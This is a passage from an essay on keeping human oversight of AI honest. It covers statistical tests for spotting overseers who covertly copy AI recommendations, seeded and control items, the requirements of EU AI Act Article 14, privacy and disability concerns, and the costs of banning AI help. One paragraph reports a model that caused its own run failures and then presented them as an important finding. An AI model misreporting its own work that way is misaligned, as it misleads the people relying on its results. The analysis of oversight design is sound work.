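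C(20, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)²⁰⁻ᵏ,

where C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from 20. Adding this up from eight errors to 20 gives the chance of a flag:

| Overseer | Error rate on these items | Chance of a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 15% | 0.6% |
| Fully coached | 60% | 98% |
| Coached on a tenth of the items | 19.5% | 3% |
| Independent, but weaker at this kind of case | 25% | 10% |
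| Fully coached by a better model | 30% | 23% |

Like the tests in chess, this test is very good at finding people who copy everything but nearly useless against people who ask rarely. An 80% chance of catching the person coached on a tenth of the items, with the same rate of false alarms, would require about 750 seeded items. The true number may be higher, because items that people get right 85% of the time probably look easy to them, and someone who consults a model only when unsure would seldom ask about these.

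The fourth row shows a problem for honest people. A second set of 20 fresh items, like the fresh matches that tested the bridge code, would clear nearly everyone who was flagged through bad luck. An independent overseer with a 15% error rate would be flagged on both sets only about once in 28,500 times. But the weaker overseer would be flagged on both about once in 97 times, because the weakness would affect both results.

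A better safeguard is to add control items that models get right but that are as hard for people as the items that fool models. A weak overseer will do badly on both, while one who secretly gets help from a model will do badly on the items that fool models and suspiciously well on the controls. The organisation can then look at the difference between the two error rates, which depends much less on the overseer's skill.

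The fewer overseers who copy, the larger the share of flags that fall on independent ones. If 50 of 1,000 overseers copy everything, the first test flags about 49 of them and about six independent ones. If only ten do, it still flags about six independent overseers, who make up more than a third of everyone flagged. An organisation that repeats the test every quarter will flag about 2.3% of its independent overseers each year. It should therefore follow up a flag by talking to the overseer and checking the logs, and should never dismiss someone because of a flag alone.

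### Why such items grow scarce

A test writer has to find items that a leading model gets wrong but people get right. If the model gets 5% of candidate items wrong, the writer has to try about 400 to find 20 that it gets wrong. If the error rate falls to 1%, the writer has to try about 2,000. Some of the 20 will be unusable because people get them wrong too. Items also become less useful as overseers talk about them or a new model solves them.

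*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Epoch AI has already removed a basic chart-making task from its evaluation because Claude Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt most of the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from the evaluation group METR, reports that the abilities models need for AI research are also getting harder to measure. Models might still fail at longer tasks, but a task that takes a day wouldn't work as a seeded item because overseers would notice it in a queue of two-minute approvals.

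Models still make mistakes that a person can spot quickly, especially where a task involves judgment. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's work, and none met Epoch's standard for its employees. In an earlier Epoch test, GPT-6 Astra set the answer-length limit too low for the models it was studying, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. An overseer could be shown a report like that and asked whether its conclusion holds.

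A seeded item also needs an answer that nobody can reasonably dispute. That is easy for a wrong calculation but much harder for a badly chosen research plan or a cluttered graph, which is where models are weakest. Models may soon get the indisputable items right, leaving an organisation with only disputable ones, which it can't fairly use to accuse anyone.

### What Article 14 asks for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk AI systems from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. The regulation amending the Act exempts systems already on the market by then unless their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The European Commission may also limit the duty for some regulated products where product law already gives equivalent protection.

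The text published by the European Commission requires oversight measures to be in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider builds these measures into the system or identifies measures for the deployer (the organisation using the system) to carry out. The provider also has to supply the system in a way that enables overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias.

It is unclear how to check that last requirement. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) says that traditional compliance tests can't easily assess it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law concentrates on providers and so neglects design and context as causes of the bias. I think this objection is good, because the deployer decides how many cases an overseer has to clear in an hour, and someone who understands automation bias can still accept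 whatever is on the screen at the end of a long shift. A deployer could get better evidence by planting wrong recommendations and counting how often overseers reject them.

Covert assistance can weaken the rule that two people must separately verify a biometric match. Suppose each person wrongly confirms 5% of false matches. If their errors are independent, both confirm only 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of them. If both secretly take their answers from one program with the same 5% error rate, 5% get through, which is 20 times as many. The Commission has to write guidelines on how to apply these requirements, and it would help to state in them that two people who rely on the same undisclosed adviser have not verified a match separately.

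### Privacy, disability and the price of a ban

The most thorough controls are also the most intrusive. A camera on a rater's desk at home also films the family, and a full screen recording may capture a bank balance or a message from a doctor. An employer can avoid much of this by supplying the computer and recording only activity in the review software. The proportionality test in the jury rules is a good guide, since it would allow a search before a major decision but forbid permanent surveillance of somebody who rates chatbot answers about recipes.

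A strict ban on devices could exclude disabled overseers. Some need a screen reader, dictation software or a hearing aid that receives sound wirelessly, and a blind reviewer may rely on an AI model to describe images. The inquest rule allows exceptions to an order to hand in devices, and the rules for an oversight room should too. The employer can approve the tool in advance and check what it does. Software that reads a page aloud word for word adds no opinion, but software that summarises the page affects which parts the reviewer hears about. Those summaries should go in the log, and a colleague using a different tool should also look at the important cases.

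A ban on help can also make oversight worse. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 to make a program run faster. Those with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result the others reached in eight. This evidence is indirect, because everyone in the pilot used AI and the task was not a review. But if approved tools speed up reviewing by as much, a person who can check 100 cases a day with them would check about 55 without them.

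Suppose unaided reviewers catch 60% of the problems in the cases they read, but have time to read only 55 of the day's 100 cases. They would catch 33% of the day's problems, so aided reviewers who read all 100 cases would do better if they caught more than 33%. The automated check in the Claude Code study caught far more dangerous commands than the testers did, so it would be foolish to forbid people like those testers to use it. A ban makes more sense when the reviewers are good, the cases are few, and the available models are likely to share the mistakes of the system under review.

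An organisation could also require unaided review for a random tenth of its cases. If those take 1.8 times as long, the total workload rises by 8%. The organisation would learn which problems its reviewers still find without a model, and the reviewers would keep some practice in finding them.
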